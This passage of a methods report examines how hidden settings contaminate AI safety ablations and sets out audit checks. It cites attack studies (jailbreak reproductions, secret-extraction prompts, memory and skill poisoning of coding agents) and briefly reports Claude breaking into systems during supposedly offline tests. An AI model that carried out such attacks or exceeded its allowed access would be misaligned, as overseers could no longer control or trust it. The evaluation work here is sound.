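| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 25.0% | not applicable | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, one model beat another in 23 of 48 configurations. On XSTest, the choice of settings could produce any ordering of the three models. Some of these reversals may be small, because a lead of one question out of 295 counts as a win. Li and colleagues also chose which configurations to test, so the win rates do not show how often published rankings are wrong.

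For an ablation, A could be the system with a safety measure and B the system without it. A rate of zero would then mean that the direction of the effect never reversed in the tested configurations. Li and colleagues did not run that test, but their results show how much an accidental difference between arms could change a score. Changing only the scoring method moved one model's TruthfulQA score by up to 46.8 points. Changing the precision of the model's weights usually had a much smaller effect, with a median of 1.7 points, but it moved one XSTest score by 20.7 points.

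The grid itself had a configuration fault. An audit of the code found eight bugs, and Li and colleagues reran everything. The most serious bug cut off the end of long prompts, which removed the question and left the worked examples. Correcting the bugs moved individual scores by as much as 51 points. The average change was under 2 points whether the prompt had zero, three or five worked examples, so checking only the averages would have missed the problem.

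### One model in three packages

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through three evaluation packages with the same nominal settings: temperature 0, no worked examples and 300 questions. One of the packages, HELM-lite, comes from Stanford.

| Package | TruthfulQA | BBQ | What it scores on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | 46.0% | not available | the probability of each answer's text |
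| HELM-lite | 61.7% | 91.0% | the probability of a joined text for each answer |
| Inspect | 67.7% | 68.3% | the probability of each answer's letter |

The packages disagree by about 22 points on each benchmark because they measure different things under the same name. A model can assign the highest probability to the wording of one answer but select the letter of another. The packages also format prompts differently and draw their own samples of questions. Different samples could explain several points but are unlikely to explain all 22. Li and colleagues could not determine how much each cause contributed without editing the task definitions inside each package.

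A team that borrows its baseline from a paper using different evaluation software could therefore measure an apparent 22-point effect from a safety measure that does nothing.

Li and colleagues propose publishing a disclosure card, called GRID, with each score to make such differences visible. The card records the settings used and a fingerprint of the model's weights, and gives the range of scores across a named set of configurations. It also shows how often a pass/fail verdict or a ranking changes, and lists what the researchers did not vary, such as system prompts and moderation. In an ablation, each arm would need its own card. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could choose a flattering set of configurations. The card also has no field for batch size or cache state, so two arms with matching cards could still differ in both.

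## What the cases share and how common the fault is

The table compares the seven documented cases. The two runs from August 2026, on Greek and on GitHub, have a row each.

| Case | Hidden setting | Arm affected | Effect on the result | What exposed it | What became of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and refusal | default safety prompt | both | made an attack look weaker | runs with and without the prompt | narrowed to one kind of attacker |
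| Greek reasoning | flag that left reasoning off | control (the "before" figure) | made an improvement look like damage | a clash with a stored result | corrected before publication |
| GitHub agents | credential never filled in | treatment | exaggerated the difference | the agent's closing message | corrected |
| Kepler | removed tools still on the disk | control | hid any difference | logs of the agents' actions | withdrawn |
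| Guardrails and disguised requests | defence given the plain request | treatment | usually exaggerated the benefit | runs with each version of the request | corrected, with many refusals reattributed to the model |
| Scaffolds | answer options missing from worker calls | treatment | made delegation look more harmful | the text each call received | partly reattributed to the missing options |
| Tamper resistance | fixed order of training examples | both | exaggerated the protection | a retest by other researchers | narrowed in a revised paper |
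| Batching | batch size | either | small shifts in either direction | rereading by hand and tests on more models | narrowed to particular models |

Every run finished and gave a believable score, and something other than the score exposed each fault. Checking only the control arm would have missed the GitHub, guardrail and scaffold faults. The tamper-resistance fault was the only one that outsiders exposed. In the other seven rows, the researchers caught the problem in their own work or, like Arditi and colleagues with the Llama 2 prompt, tested the setting deliberately and published both results.

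### Does contamination always hide an effect?

Half the rows in the table show an exaggerated effect, so a measured benefit isn't necessarily a minimum. Readers who know the clinical meaning of contamination might assume that a clean experiment could only have found a larger benefit, which is true of Kepler but not of those rows.

Let $T$ and $C$ be the attack success rates that clean treatment and control arms would have had, and let the fault shift them by $e_T$ and $e_C$. Then

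$$\text{observed difference} = (T - C) + (e_T - e_C).$$

The result depends on which arm changes more. The figures below are invented, except those in the last row, which come from the earlier example of a guardrail that overlaps with the model's own refusals.

| Fault | Control arm | Treatment arm | True difference | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail left on in half the control runs | 60% becomes 40% | 20% | −40 points | −20 points |
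| Guardrail given the plain request behind a disguise | 60% | 20% becomes 5% | −40 points | −55 points |
| Attack badly tuned | 90% becomes 85% | 80% becomes 25% | −10 points | −60 points |
| Hidden safety prompt in both arms | 80% becomes 10% | 40% becomes 5% | −40 points | −5 points |

A badly tuned attack and a hidden safety prompt both make attacks less likely to succeed in both arms, but they bias the result in opposite directions. Even a poor attack succeeds against an undefended model, so bad tuning mainly lowers the attack success rate against the defended model and makes the defense look more effective than it is. A hidden safety prompt makes the defense look less effective, because it mainly lowers the rate in the control arm, where there is more room for it to drop. A setting that is the same in both arms can therefore bias the comparison in either direction.

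The size of the error can also vary widely for a single fault. Zhang and colleagues tested ECSO on seven combinations of hosted model and disguise. Giving ECSO the plain request inflated its benefit by 18 to 60 points in six of them. They relate this to older work on defences. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that a family of defences for image classifiers seemed robust because the evaluation was broken, and a 2024 study found that privacy defences were similarly overstated. The cause there was a weak attack, as in the third row above.

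Published errors in tests of new defences may overstate the benefit more often than they understate it, because a developer has more reason to look for a bug after measuring no benefit than after measuring a 60-point one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe something like this in their Greek study. Each finding they later withdrew or corrected had "agreed with what we expected", and they believed it until they ran a control. But expectations can favour a null result too. Wu's finding that Kepler added nothing was believable because extra tools often don't help an agent. Nobody has counted published errors by direction, so the tendency to overstate remains a guess.

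### How often papers leave settings out

Three rates are easy to confuse: how often papers don't report a setting, how often a different setting would change the result, and how often an arm differed from its description. A comparison can be uncontaminated even if the paper doesn't report the system prompt. Likewise, when both arms of an ablation use the same batches, the comparison can be sound even if the score depends heavily on batch size.

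Omission is the best documented of the three. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed all 72 papers centred on language models at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half of these papers study the safety or security of the models themselves. In 53 of the 72 (74%), the description was too vague to identify the exact model, and in another nine it was too vague for part of the work. None of the papers discussed the problem. Two reviewers read each paper, but the standard was demanding, since a paper could fail by leaving out a snapshot date or the precision of the weights.

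Code can fill some of these gaps when it is available. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found public repositories for 44% of 382 papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination, and for 87% of 31 safety benchmarks. Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification. Teams that have to repair the code themselves may do so differently and end up running different tests under the same name. The 382 papers came from curated reading lists, so code may be scarcer in less prominent work.

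Agent benchmark papers do no better on a stricter standard. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) found that none of eight agent papers fully specified its harness, and that two of 12 papers fully specified their inference settings. Full marks for the harness required a fingerprint of the exact software environment, which no paper gave. The standard for inference settings was looser, and one of the two papers that met it did not report its random seed, the software that ran the open models, or the date of the tests. A single auditor scored the papers, which are not about safety.

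In software engineering, *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found that 16% of papers gave the exact model version, while 70% printed their prompts word for word. A printed prompt is normally the text the researchers wrote, so it may omit anything that a chat template added.

A paper can mention a setting without telling readers its value. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, says it left every model's system prompt at the default "to ensure fairness". A survey might well count the system prompt as reported, but readers can't tell from that statement what text the models received. Defaults also differ between models and between versions of the same model's software, so using them does not give every model the same conditions. Nothing here suggests that the paper's baselines are wrong.

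### How often a different setting would matter

Some omitted details can change a safety score greatly. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. They also tested copies of CodeLlama 7B, compressed to eight bits per weight, from Ollama and TheBloke, two popular sources of compressed models. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time on the Ollama copy and 63% on the TheBloke copy, while the uncompressed versions were about equal, at 18% and 19%. A team that took its compressed control model from one source and its compressed treatment model from the other could therefore find an effect of almost 50 percentage points without applying any safety measure.

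Results are also sensitive to the scoring method and the random seed for training. Gringras calculated that a keyword-based test for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings in the scaffolding study. In the Greek study, changing only the seed moved the average score by 7.7 points, more than any difference the researchers had attributed to their data or training recipe. They estimated that a reliable test of their largest effect, 6.3 points, would need about 11 training runs in each arm. This estimate is rough because it rests on the spread of three runs, but most ablations that involve training have far fewer than 11.

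Conclusions can change even when every model output stays the same. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model variants by how consistently they inferred the structure of a prompt. The researchers then audited their own analysis and found that the full ranking no longer held.

These examples show how much settings can change results, but people choose examples of sensitivity because they are striking. Reproduction studies that work from a fixed list of results find smaller discrepancies. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to reimplement 30 published attacks and tested each under settings matched to its original paper. The new success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, with almost no net bias up or down, and only two fell more than 10 points short. The procedure somewhat favored agreement, because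 a large shortfall triggered another attempt to fix the code.

Fang and colleagues tested reported attack rates, not baselines. Even a successful reproduction would not rule out a contaminated baseline. If a default leaves a safety prompt in the control arm, rerunning the same code keeps the prompt there and reproduces the wrong number.

### How often the baseline is contaminated

No survey appears to have measured how often the control arms of safety ablations are contaminated. The existing evidence comes from a few projects that audited themselves.

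Kirouane and Petrocheilos report five findings they withdrew or corrected, plus the reasoning flag, which they caught before its numbers reached a table. One withdrawn finding was a 3-point loss of common sense across all 12 of their fine-tuned models. When they asked for a single letter instead of a long answer, the loss became a 1.7-point gain. In another case, a fine-tuned model showed a spurious 30-point advantage because their scorer looked for an answer anywhere in the response instead of on the requested line. The others involved test questions that overlapped with the training data, translations that favoured the fine-tuned models, and misread Greek numbers.

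The study doesn't give the total number of findings checked, so the five wrong results can't be turned into a rate. Only one of the five, the reasoning flag, involved a configuration default, and the study was not about safety. These errors are better evidence that a careful team can believe several wrong results at once than that contaminated baselines are common.

In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) describe a case closer to this fault. They audited software in which AI agents learn to send electric cars to charging stations. A flag was supposed to switch off a change to the agents' reward, but one part of the change, a limit on the reward's size, stayed on, so the "off" arm was partly treated. They showed this in the code but did not measure how much it affected the results.

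The simulated stations and the agents also drew from the same stream of random numbers. Two runs with the same seed were supposed to face the same station failures, so that researchers could compare them as a pair. But an agent that used more random numbers changed which stations failed. In an earlier ablation of the reward, the failure records differed within all 42 pairs.

The evidence does not show that this overturned the ablation, which had found no effect that survived correction for its 24 statistical tests. Moumni and colleagues then ran 56 new simulations, with and without the shared stream, and saw no detectable change in that conclusion. However, neither experiment could have produced a result that survived correction, however large the effect. With seven pairs, the smallest p-value their test can produce is $2/2^7$, or about 0.016. After correction, the smallest p-value had to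 be below about 0.002 in the original 24 tests and 0.006 in the eight new ones. Even without correction, the smallest p-value in the new tests was 0.22, so there is no hint of a hidden reversal. Moumni and colleagues state that an audit of one project can't show how often such defects occur elsewhere.

The rate also depends on whether one counts runs or comparisons. Wu's audit flagged six of Kepler's 330 runs, which is under 2%, but those six were the entire control arm of its only ablation, so that ablation was affected. For published claims, it is better to count comparisons.

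### Only authors who check can disclose

An outsider can rerun public code, but often only the original team has the logs that would show what happened. If the team never looks, the paper reads exactly like a clean one. Let $N$ be the number of published ablations, $\pi$ the share that are contaminated, and $c$ the share of contaminated ones whose authors find the fault and publish it. Then

$$\text{number of disclosures} = N \pi c.$$

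Suppose a field has 1,000 ablations and seven disclosures of contamination. Those disclosures are equally consistent with 1% of the ablations being contaminated, if authors find and publish 70% of faults, and with 14% being contaminated, if they find and publish 5%.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction. A team that audits its code and finds nothing has little to write about, so clean audits seldom become papers. Nearly all the published audits found something, but this does not mean that nearly all projects are faulty.

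Disclosure also makes careful researchers look worse than careless ones. Moumni and colleagues list ten defects, five of which they found while rebuilding the benchmark after fixing the first five. Wu withdrew the Kepler ablation, and also withdrew a flattering comparison of running costs because the local counters had missed most of the cached text. A reader who ranked projects by admitted errors would put both projects near the bottom and would have no information about the projects that never checked.

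### A survey that would measure the rate

A useful survey would start from a complete list of papers, not from known problems. One reasonable list is every paper from one year of the main machine learning, language and security conferences that reports a harm metric with and without some safety measure. The surveyors would randomly draw papers within each conference, then one comparison from each paper, so that a paper with 30 ablations doesn't count 30 times. Two people would independently rerun enough of each arm to see what the model received and whether the safety measure was active, and compare that with the paper's description.

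The number of comparisons needed for a margin of error $E$ is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\pi(1 - \pi)}{E^2}.$$

If the true rate is near 10%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points requires about 140 comparisons. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest 50 to 100 papers and a second auditor for a representative survey of disclosure. That sample is large enough to study a problem as common as missing model versions, but too small to measure a rarer fault precisely. Finding five contaminated comparisons in 100 would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%, and finding none in 100 would still be compatible with a rate of 3%.

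The surveyors would need to sample even more papers because many don't have public code. If 44% have public repositories, as Chu and colleagues found, the surveyors would need to sample about 320 papers to get 140 they can rerun. Chu and colleagues spent over 220 person-hours on 27 repositories, or about eight hours each, so 140 would take more than 1,100 person-hours. Computing would be an additional cost.

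The surveyors can't just drop the papers without code. Suppose 14 of the 140 comparisons are contaminated. If the other 180 papers are all clean, the overall rate is 4%, and if they are all contaminated, it is 61%. The surveyors could narrow this range by choosing some of the 180 at random and pressing their authors for logs. Logs are useful even where the code is public, because a rerun on a new machine will not reproduce a stray environment variable from the old one. A survey based only on reruns would therefore tend to undercount contaminated comparisons.

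It should also report how often correcting the fault changes the paper's conclusion, which is a separate and probably lower figure. The fault in the charging study made no detectable difference, while the one in Kepler's case invalidated the whole comparison.

### Reading an ablation without its resolved configuration

Most readers will have to judge published ablations without such a survey. If a paper doesn't report its configuration, that is not evidence that the configuration was contaminated. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found many omissions but no false statements in the 12 papers they reviewed, and they note that a paper with a low disclosure score may still report careful work.

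If the sample is large enough, readers can accept that the two sets of runs gave different results. The cause is less certain, because the difference reflects the combined effect of everything that changed between the arms, which may include more than the safety measure the paper names.

Sometimes the published numbers limit how bad a leak could have been. Suppose a paper reports that a guardrail blocks 90% of the test requests, and that attack success in the control arm was 60%. If the guardrail had been active in a share $p_C$ of the control runs, at most 10% of the attacks in those runs could have succeeded. Even if every attack in the remaining runs succeeded, the control arm's rate could not exceed

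$$(1 - p_C) + 0.1\,p_C = 1 - 0.9\,p_C.$$

For this to reach 60%, $p_C$ can be no more than 0.44. The guardrail may have been active in some of the control runs, but it cannot have been on by default in all of them. A control arm with 5% attack success does not rule out such a default, because the low rate could come from a cautious model, a hidden safety prompt or the guardrail itself.

A result near zero is therefore the hardest to interpret, particularly when the baseline is also low. It doesn't justify removing a safety measure unless the paper shows that the control arm lacked it. The same evidence is needed to claim that a safety measure is redundant because the rest of the system does just as well without it.

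A large reported benefit is better evidence that the measure does something, but it is a minimum only if the likely faults would make the benefit look smaller than it is. Before treating it as a minimum, a reader should look for signs that the defence received only what an attacker would send, and that the attack was strong enough to break other defended models. If the paper doesn't establish both, the true benefit could be much smaller than the reported one.

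The size of an effect also limits what could have caused it. Batching is too weak to explain a 20-point effect, but a changed system prompt or a differently compressed copy of the model could produce one. A reader who knows that both arms used the same model files and software can set aside many of these possibilities, even without a full list of settings.

Comparisons between papers deserve the least trust. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on the same programming benchmark differed by about ten points. The evaluations used different harnesses. Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon on both reports and the benchmark's code but still could not tell which score to cite. If one score had been the baseline for an ablation and the other the treatment, the difference would have looked like an effect of the ablation.

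## How to force every setting to a known value, and check that it worked

Suppose a team wants to measure how much one sentence in the system prompt, "Refuse any request that could cause harm," lowers attack success on a Qwen 2.5 model that runs on the team's own server. The team sends the model 400 harmful requests with the sentence (the treatment arm) and the same 400 without it (the control arm). An old environment variable could add another safety prompt to the control arm, the chat template could insert its default system prompt, or a cache could return replies from the other arm.

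The team should set every setting to a known value first, then compare what the two arms received, and only then look at the attack success rates. If it sees the rates first, it will probably search harder for faults when the result is disappointing.

### Starting with nothing inherited

On Linux and macOS, the command `env -i` starts a program without any of the session's environment variables. The team adds back only the ones the program needs:

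```
env -i PATH=/usr/bin HOME=/runs/a/home python3 run_arm.py settings_a.json
```

The new `HOME` matters because many programs read personal configuration files from the home folder. An empty environment doesn't stop a tool such as Inspect from finding a `.env` file in a parent folder, so each arm also needs a new folder outside the team's other projects. Running each arm in a container also works, because a container has its own file system, as long as the team doesn't mount its own folders in the container. In tests of agents, neutral folder names such as `a` and `b` are safer than `treatment` and `control`, because an agent can read the name of the folder it works in.

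Next, the team lists every option with a value for each arm. It should take the list from the installed version of the software instead of from memory, and include any options in the chat template, since the flag that left reasoning off in the Greek study was one of those. Part of the list might look like this:

| Setting | Arm A (treatment) | Arm B (control) |
|---|---|---|
| System message | "Refuse any request that could cause harm." | empty |
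| Model weights | fingerprint of the files | the same |
| Chat template | fingerprint of a saved copy | the same |
| Temperature | 0 | 0 |
| Reply limit | 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Guardrail | off | off |
| Stored replies | off | off |
| Folder | `/runs/a` | `/runs/b` |

An empty system message is not the same as a missing one. If the message is missing, Qwen 2.5's template inserts its default prompt, whereas an explicitly empty message prevents this. The script should therefore refuse to run if any option has no value:

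```
missing = ALL_OPTIONS - settings.keys()
unknown = settings.keys() - ALL_OPTIONS
if missing or unknown:
    raise SystemExit(f"missing: {missing}, unknown: {unknown}")
```

The check for unknown options catches misspellings. If an update adds an option, the updated list will include it, and the run will stop until someone chooses a value.

Each fingerprint in the table is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the file changes. A version name is weaker evidence because developers can update a file without renaming it, as happened with Llama 3.1's chat template. The team should also fingerprint the harness, the request file and the judge.

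A recorded value can still be a bad one. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested whether language models do better on a benchmark's published questions than on rewritten versions, which could mean the models had seen the questions in training. They pinned the exact version of each model and limited answers to 320 tokens, which cut off about 30% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to maths questions. When they raised the limit to 768 tokens and let the scorer accept the model's usual answer format, its score on the published questions rose from 71% to 93%. The difference between its scores on published and rewritten questions stayed within a point of zero in both runs, so this shared setting distorted the scores but not the comparison. Results on science questions, whose scoring involved neither the limit nor the answer format, were identical in the rerun, which is good evidence that nothing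 else had changed.

Files need to be reset and checked as well as options. *HarnessSafe* tests attacks that plant malicious text in an agent's memory, skills or files, where a later harmless task can trigger it. Files left over from one trial would ruin the next, so every trial starts from a fresh copy of the case with its own settings and session history, where the harness allows this. The software lists the protected configuration before and after each trial, and an unexplained change makes the trial invalid. This check would also detect an agent that rewrites its own instruction file.

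### Comparing what the two arms received

The settings file records what the team asked for, which may differ from what the program used. The team should save the resolved configuration and the exact text the model receives after templating.

A short program can then compare the arms for all 400 requests. Let $s$ be the safety sentence, and let $t_i$ and $c_i$ be the texts that the model received for request $i$ in the treatment and control arms. The program checks that $s$ appears once in $t_i$ and never in $c_i$, and that

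$$t_i \text{ with } s \text{ removed} = c_i.$$

If any pair fails, the difference usually points to the cause:

| What the comparison finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| the sentence in arm A, nothing in its place in arm B | none; this is the intended contrast |
| the sentence in arm A, "You are Qwen..." in arm B | the template filled in a missing system message |
| the sentence in both arms | a leftover variable, or stored prompts from the treatment arm |
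| the sentence in neither arm | the harness ignored the option, or reused the control arm's prompts |
| the sentence in arm A, and a different date in each arm | the template added the current date |

The text doesn't show the temperature, the reply limit or any separate guardrail, so the program must also compare the resolved configurations. Only the system message and the folder should differ between them.

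With agents, this exact comparison works only for the first call, because the runs diverge after that. For later calls, the program can still check whether the sentence is present and list the instruction files the agent loaded.

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested a method that warns an agent when a tool returns a suspicious result, such as a negative price. In one study they inserted faults into tool results, but an audit found that only 58% of the faults had reached the intended tool. The audit also found that their count of detected faults included warnings about tools with no inserted fault, and that they had not recorded the altered results the agents received. They discarded the run and repeated the study, saving every altered result and a list of the fields that had changed. They disclose that they designed the repeat after seeing the first run's outcomes.

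### Checking that the treatment took effect

A manipulation check should decide whether a run counts at all. *HarnessSafe* applies this rule to an experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. With the whole attack in place, 72 of 279 cases ended in a security violation. The researchers then removed one part of the attack at a time:

| What the researchers changed | Successful attacks (of 279) |
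|---|---|
| nothing | 72 |
| replaced the malicious source with a harmless one of the same form | 1 |
| stopped the malicious text from persisting | 7 |
| replaced the task that triggers the attack | 0 |
| deleted the stored text just before that task | 5 |

The low numbers are weak evidence unless the researchers actually made each change. A crashed run also produces no successful attack, so counting it as safe would make any change look effective. *HarnessSafe* treats a run as invalid if nobody can verify its change, and counts it neither for nor against the treatment. This rule would void all six Kepler controls. The software must also confirm that unrelated files stayed the same. Before concluding that an agent never touched the malicious text, it must establish that the log would have recorded any contact.

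The rule also lets researchers replace an invalid run after repairing the cause, but not repeat a valid one because they dislike the result. This addresses the concern from the GitHub study, where attention naturally went to the runs that failed.

Requiring a valid result in all five arms removed 49 of the original 328 cases. If a treatment makes runs fail, dropping those runs can bias the comparison, so the paper should report how many runs were invalid in each arm. The published files don't link each case's five results, so outsiders can check the totals but not how the results were paired.

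For the safety sentence, comparing the texts is enough to show that the model received it. Other treatments also need a check that they had an effect. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained a small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, on 100 questions from the ARC science test to see whether their method would detect this. Here, contamination means leaked test questions, not unintended settings. They decided beforehand to treat the leak as a failure and stop unless accuracy improved by at least 0.05 more on the leaked questions than on 100 other questions.

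The result was −0.220. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points, while accuracy on the others rose by 4. Training loss, the usual sign that a model is learning, still improved from 1.01 to 0.16. Without the preset threshold, the researchers could have concluded that leaked questions give a model no advantage.

The leaked examples ended with a line such as "Answer: A.", but the scorer showed the model no letters and selected the answer whose text was the most likely continuation of the question. The training had mostly taught the model to favour the first option, which it chose for 68% of the leaked questions and 19% of the questions it had not seen. When Opoku and Banahene replaced the letter with the text of the correct answer and kept the other training settings the same, the check rose to +0.490.

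Their registered plan had ruled out another ARC study whatever the outcome, and they acknowledge breaking it. The repair still seems reasonable because they could show the mismatch from the code alone, published the failed study in full, and decided in advance how they would interpret the new results.

A manipulation check should not rely on the study's outcome. If the team accepted that the manipulation had worked only when the safety sentence lowered attack success, it would throw out every real finding of no effect. It could instead put a different instruction in the same field, such as "End every reply with the word *done*," and run 20 harmless requests. If the replies end with that word, the model receives and follows instructions in that field.

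### Two identical arms

Running the control arm twice under different labels shows how large a difference can arise with no treatment at all. Suppose each arm receives the same $n$ requests, and a share $d$ of them get a harmful reply in one arm but not in the other. If the arms are really identical, 95% of the differences between their attack success rates will fall within about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{d/n}.$$

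When attack success is near 50% and the replies are independent, half the requests get different outcomes, so $d = 0.5$. With 100 requests per arm, two identical arms can then differ by 14 points by chance. At temperature 0, most replies should stay the same, and the margin is much smaller:

| Requests per arm | $d$ = 50% | $d$ = 10% | $d$ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 6 points | 3 points |
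| 400 | 7 points | 3 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 2 points | 0.9 points |

Panthi and Abdelfattah ran something close to this test on 114 pairs of tasks without inserted faults, where their monitor gave a warning in only 14. Each arm completed 74 tasks, but five pairs succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it. The formula gives a margin of 5.4 points, close to their own margin of 5.3. Ten outcomes changed even though the net difference was zero, so a team should publish $d$ as well as the difference.

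The formula also assumes the requests are independent. *HarnessSafe* has 328 cases from only 79 designs, and cautions against treating variants of one design as independent samples. If 100 requests consist of 25 ideas with four wordings each, and all four wordings of an idea always get the same outcome, the margin at $d = 0.5$ is 28 points instead of 14.

Comparing two identical arms can reveal a slower server, a change over time or files that carry over between runs, but not a safety prompt left on in both, because the arms would still match.

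### A known positive control

A positive control is a treatment that should certainly produce an effect. The team could replace the safety sentence with "Reply to every request with only the words *I can't help with that*." Attack success should then fall almost to zero. If it doesn't, the prompt may not be reaching the model, the model may not be following it, or the judge may be mislabelling refusals.

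A positive control can show that a correctly implemented method still misses the effect it was designed to detect. After the repair, Opoku and Banahene had a model with a large, deliberate leak. Training on the leaked questions had raised its accuracy by 49 points on the original wording and 51 points on the rewritten questions. Their method tests for an advantage on the original wording, so it measured a gap of −2 points and missed the leak. The rewritten questions kept the same answer options, so memorising the answers helped about equally with both. Finding no gap on ARC therefore doesn't rule out a leak of this kind.

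The team also needs to know whether it could detect an effect of realistic size, since the effect of an instruction to refuse everything is very easy to detect. Opoku and Banahene added an artificial 10-point advantage to their real data and repeated the analysis thousands of times. Their full rule for claiming an advantage detected it in 5% of simulated audits on maths questions and 11% on science questions. A simpler test of the difference between original and rewritten questions detected it in at least 96%. The full rule rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses a 10-point advantage so often that a negative result is almost no evidence against one.

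The safety-prompt team could run a similar simulation on its control arm. The team would relabel enough harmful replies as refusals to lower attack success by 10 points, then count how often its statistical test detects the drop.

### A same-day baseline

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested DeepSeek V4 Flash without warnings in two studies that used the same 57 tasks. It completed 12 in the first study and 17 in the second. With a warning on every tool result, it completed 19 in the second study. The warnings therefore added 3.5 percentage points to the second study's baseline, but would have appeared to add 12.3 if compared with the first study's.

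Chance could produce a gap of five tasks out of 57, so the baseline may not have changed. But a team with several old baselines could choose one that makes its results look better, perhaps without meaning to, and running both arms on the same day removes that choice.

Alternating the arms is better still. If the team sends all 400 treatment requests in the morning and all 400 control requests in the afternoon, a server change at noon will look like an effect of the prompt. Panthi and Abdelfattah mixed the two arms in random order in their main experiment, which spreads any such change across both.

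### A sham arm

The safety sentence also adds seven words to an otherwise empty system message, and having any system prompt might change the model's behavior. The team can test this with a third arm using an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "The library is open every weekday morning." Suppose attack success is 60% with no prompt, 55% with the library sentence and 35% with the safety sentence. The safety sentence's meaning then accounts for about 20 of the 25 points. The other five could be chance, because the margin of error with 400 requests can be as large as 7 points.

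A sham treatment must leave out the active part of the real one, which researchers can easily misidentify. Panthi and Abdelfattah compared several ways of giving an agent the same general warning that a tool's result might be unreliable. A warning on every result seemed to work best, raising task completion by 14 points on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 21 on V4 Pro, which suggested that constant caution helps.

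But the software had also attached a list of alternative tools to every warning. An audit found that none of the 270 tool descriptions gave the agent this information. On V4 Pro, 14 tasks succeeded only with the constant warnings, and in nine of them the agent first turned to an alternative from the list. The researchers then repeated the test with an extra arm in which the warning was the same but the list was gone:

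| Arm | V4 Flash | V4 Pro | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 17 of 57 | 12 of 57 | 25.4% |
| Warning without the list | 14 of 57 | 16 of 57 | 26.3% |
| Warning with the list | 19 of 57 | 24 of 57 | 37.7% |

The full warning beat the stripped version by 11.40 points, while the stripped version beat no warning by only 0.88. The one field missing from the stripped version therefore appeared to account for nearly all the benefit. The software had checked every warning, and the field was in all 1,216 full warnings and none of the 1,090 stripped ones.

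The result is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. The 95% interval for the list's benefit is 2.6 to 20.2 points. For the stripped warning it is −6.1 to +7.9 points, so the warning alone could help somewhat. No arm had the list without a warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the list works by itself.

### How many transcripts to read

Automatic checks find only the faults that someone thought to look for, so a person should also read some complete transcripts. If a fault affects a share $q$ of the runs, the chance that a random sample of $n$ transcripts includes at least one faulty run is

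$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

| Share of runs affected ($q$) | Chance of catching it in 10 transcripts | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

A team that reads 59 transcripts and finds nothing wrong can be about 95% confident that the fault affects less than 5% of runs. It needs to read 59 from each arm, because a fault may affect only one. This assumes that the reader recognises the fault whenever it appears. If the reader notices it only half the time, the chance of catching a fault that affects 5% of runs falls from 95% to 78%.

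Reading 59 transcripts is usually enough for an ablation. By the dilution formula, a guardrail left on in 5% of the control runs would shrink a 40-point effect to 38 points, and most studies can't measure a difference that small. Reading thousands of transcripts to rule out a 0.1% fault rate would be a poor use of time.

That reasoning fails when a single event can do serious harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for break-ins by Claude during supposedly offline tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident. The formula assumes a random draw from all the runs, so even a large sample from an incomplete list can miss a fault entirely.

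Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. To find faults this rare, a team has to scan every transcript automatically. If each incident was in a single transcript, a random sample would have needed to cover just over half of the 481 million for a 95% chance of including even one.

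### Anthropic's guidance on safety evaluations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends how to design, run and report such evaluations, based on the company's own experience. The audit for the safety sentence follows much the same sequence. According to the guidance, a safety evaluation is essentially meant to answer the question, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" An ablation must also establish that the model received the specified input and that a change in its behaviour came from the component under test.

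Anthropic uses safety evaluations to help decide which safeguards to release with a model, and an ablation can directly inform that decision. According to the guidance, when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations. This is also a two-arm comparison, with the new model as the treatment. If the new model has a different chat template or has reasoning on by default, part of the improvement may come from the settings. Anthropic could measure that part by testing both models with the same settings, and again with each model's own defaults.

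### Hosted systems and bare baselines

The safety-prompt team can fix nearly everything because it runs the model itself. With a hosted model, the provider may change the weights, filters or hardware, and the team can't fingerprint any of them. Careful researchers also run into this limit. *HarnessSafe* left Gemini 3.5 Flash's sampling and reasoning settings at the provider's defaults. It also gives no time limit for five of its seven harnesses because its records had not kept a single value. It reports these limits as "not retained", which is better than guessing, but readers still don't know which values to use to repeat the test.

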